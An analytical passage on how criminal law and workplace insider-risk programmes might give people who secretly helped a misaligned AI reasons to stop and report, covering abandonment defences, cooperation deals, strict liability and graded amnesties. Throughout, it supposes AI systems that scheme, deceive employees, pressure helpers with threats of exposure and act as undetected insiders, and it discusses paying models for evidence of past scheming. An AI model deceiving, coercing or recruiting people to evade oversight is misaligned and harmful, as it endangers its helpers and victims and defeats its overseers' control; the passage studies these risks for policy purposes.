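Criminal law is more generous to people who stop early. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on for their laws, someone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempted crime has a full defence. Stopping because the risk of being caught has risen doesn't count as voluntary. The rule therefore protects someone who has a change of heart before the harm is done, but not someone who leaves because his side is losing. An offer to a committed core would need to reach people who leave for that second reason.

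Someone who has already committed a crime can usually hope for a lighter sentence in return for cooperating. US federal law lets a judge go below a mandatory minimum if prosecutors request it because the defendant has helped them investigate or prosecute "another person". An AI isn't legally a person, so the rule, read literally, might not cover a helper who could inform only on the AI, although judges can take cooperation into account in other ways when no minimum applies. Prosecutors also decide whether to make the request, so the helper has to start talking before he knows what he will get. The American cartel rule avoids that problem, but no similar rule exists for people who have helped an AI.

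A helper who acted under threat of exposure would generally have no defence of duress, because duress usually requires a threat of death or serious injury. A court might still reduce the sentence.

Workplace security programmes could catch some cases earlier. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes that the US government's definition of insider risk covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it already includes an employee deceived by an AI. But the paper finds that existing policies have not been adapted to AI systems that are themselves insiders. A programme designed to find a disloyal employee or a faulty machine could miss the two acting together.

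### Proposals and objections

Krook wants to close the gaps in liability by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent. This would give victims someone to hold responsible and make people more careful about whom they work for, but it would also turn some innocent agents into offenders. Under strict liability, a man who delivered a parcel and later realised what was in it might have to go to the police as a suspect rather than as a witness. If legislators adopt Krook's idea, they should exempt people who report promptly after learning the truth.

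A graded system could treat people according to what they had done:

- Someone who was deceived, or who broke only workplace rules, could report without losing his job or facing charges.
- Someone who had committed a serious crime could get a fixed reduction for a full confession, with a larger one for the first to come forward.
- Someone who had killed would still go to prison, but for less time than if he had stayed silent.

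The largest reductions in punishment would go to people who have done little harm, but those guilty of the worst crimes would still have some reason to stop. The terms should be set in law, because an employer can promise Nora her job but cannot promise that prosecutors won't charge her. General Giraud's safe-conduct failed to protect Pucheu for much the same reason. The reporting channel also has to run outside any system the AI can read.

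Such offers could encourage wrongdoing. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* discusses proposals to offer deals to AI systems themselves, which raise the same problem. If developers pay a model for evidence of its past scheming, it could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A human helper could likewise plan to take part for a while and then take the offer. Offering reduced punishment but no payment, and only for acts before a fixed date, would make this much less attractive.

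Both kinds of offer are also hard to make believable. Researchers often place AI models in simulated situations, so a model has reason to suspect that an offer is a trick. Transformer reports proposals for honesty policies that would mark genuine offers as genuine. People would have similar doubts if police used false amnesties to catch helpers. The future confessions lost because of one successful trick could outweigh the arrests it produced.

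Deals with AI systems could also put pressure on their human helpers. If a model could earn something by revealing what it had done, it might name the people who had helped it. Like a firm that fears its partner will confess first, a helper who expected this would do better to report before the AI did, but only if reporting first brought him a real benefit. Otherwise he would have a reason to stop the model from talking.

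Victims have a more serious objection. The dead patient's family might see Nora get a shorter sentence because she had useful information, while someone who did less but knew nothing useful got no reduction. The family might not otherwise get a full public account of what happened, but that doesn't make the bargain fair.

A reporting service would also hear from many people who had done nothing criminal, including some who wrongly believed they had served a secret AI. Sorting these reports would take time, and some callers would need medical help more than legal advice. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* begins with an offer to archive AI personas for users who feel their relationship with an AI is unhealthy but still care about it. These users can then step back without feeling asked to betray the AI. Nobody has measured whether this works, but it is consistent with the Colombian finding that believers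 who would not switch sides might still agree to stop.

Fear of collaborators could harm people who have only expressed an opinion. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that giving AI systems rights, or training them to think they might deserve rights, would make them much harder to control. He may be right about that, but disagreeing with him isn't the same as helping an AI against anyone. People who disagree would have more reason to hide their contacts with AI systems, and less reason to report anything alarming they saw, if employers or the police treated them as suspects.
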